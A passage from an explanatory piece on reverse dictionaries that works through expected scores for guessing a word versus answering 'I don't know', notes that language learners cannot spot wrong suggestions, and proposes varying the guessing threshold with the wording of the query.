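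The earlier example can include this argument. Suppose a wrong word loses 3 points if the user believes it but only 0.1 if the user recognises the mistake. If users catch a share r of the wrong words, naming A scores −1.2 + 1.595r on average. This is above 0, the score for "I don't know", when r is above about 75%. A direct guess is then the better reply, even though it is wrong more often than right.

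But people can't recognise a word they never learned. *Sõnajaht* (2024) describes a reverse dictionary and lists language learners among the people it can help. A learner who asks what the tip of a shoelace is called can't use memory to choose "aglet" over "eyelet" or an invented word. The tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't cover this problem, because their simulated users knew what they had meant and could reject an answer that missed it. Someone doing a reverse lookup also knows the intended meaning, but may not know what the proposed word means.

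Developers could therefore vary the threshold with the wording of the query. It could be lower for "It's on the tip of my tongue and starts with s", which suggests that the user will recognise the word, than for "Is there a word for this?" At a threshold of 0.4, a wrong answer loses 0.67 points and naming A earns 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.67 = 0.08 on average, so a guess is worthwhile, but at 0.75 it isn't. Even at the lower threshold, the guess should come with a warning that it may be wrong, because tip-of-the-tongue states can be illusory.
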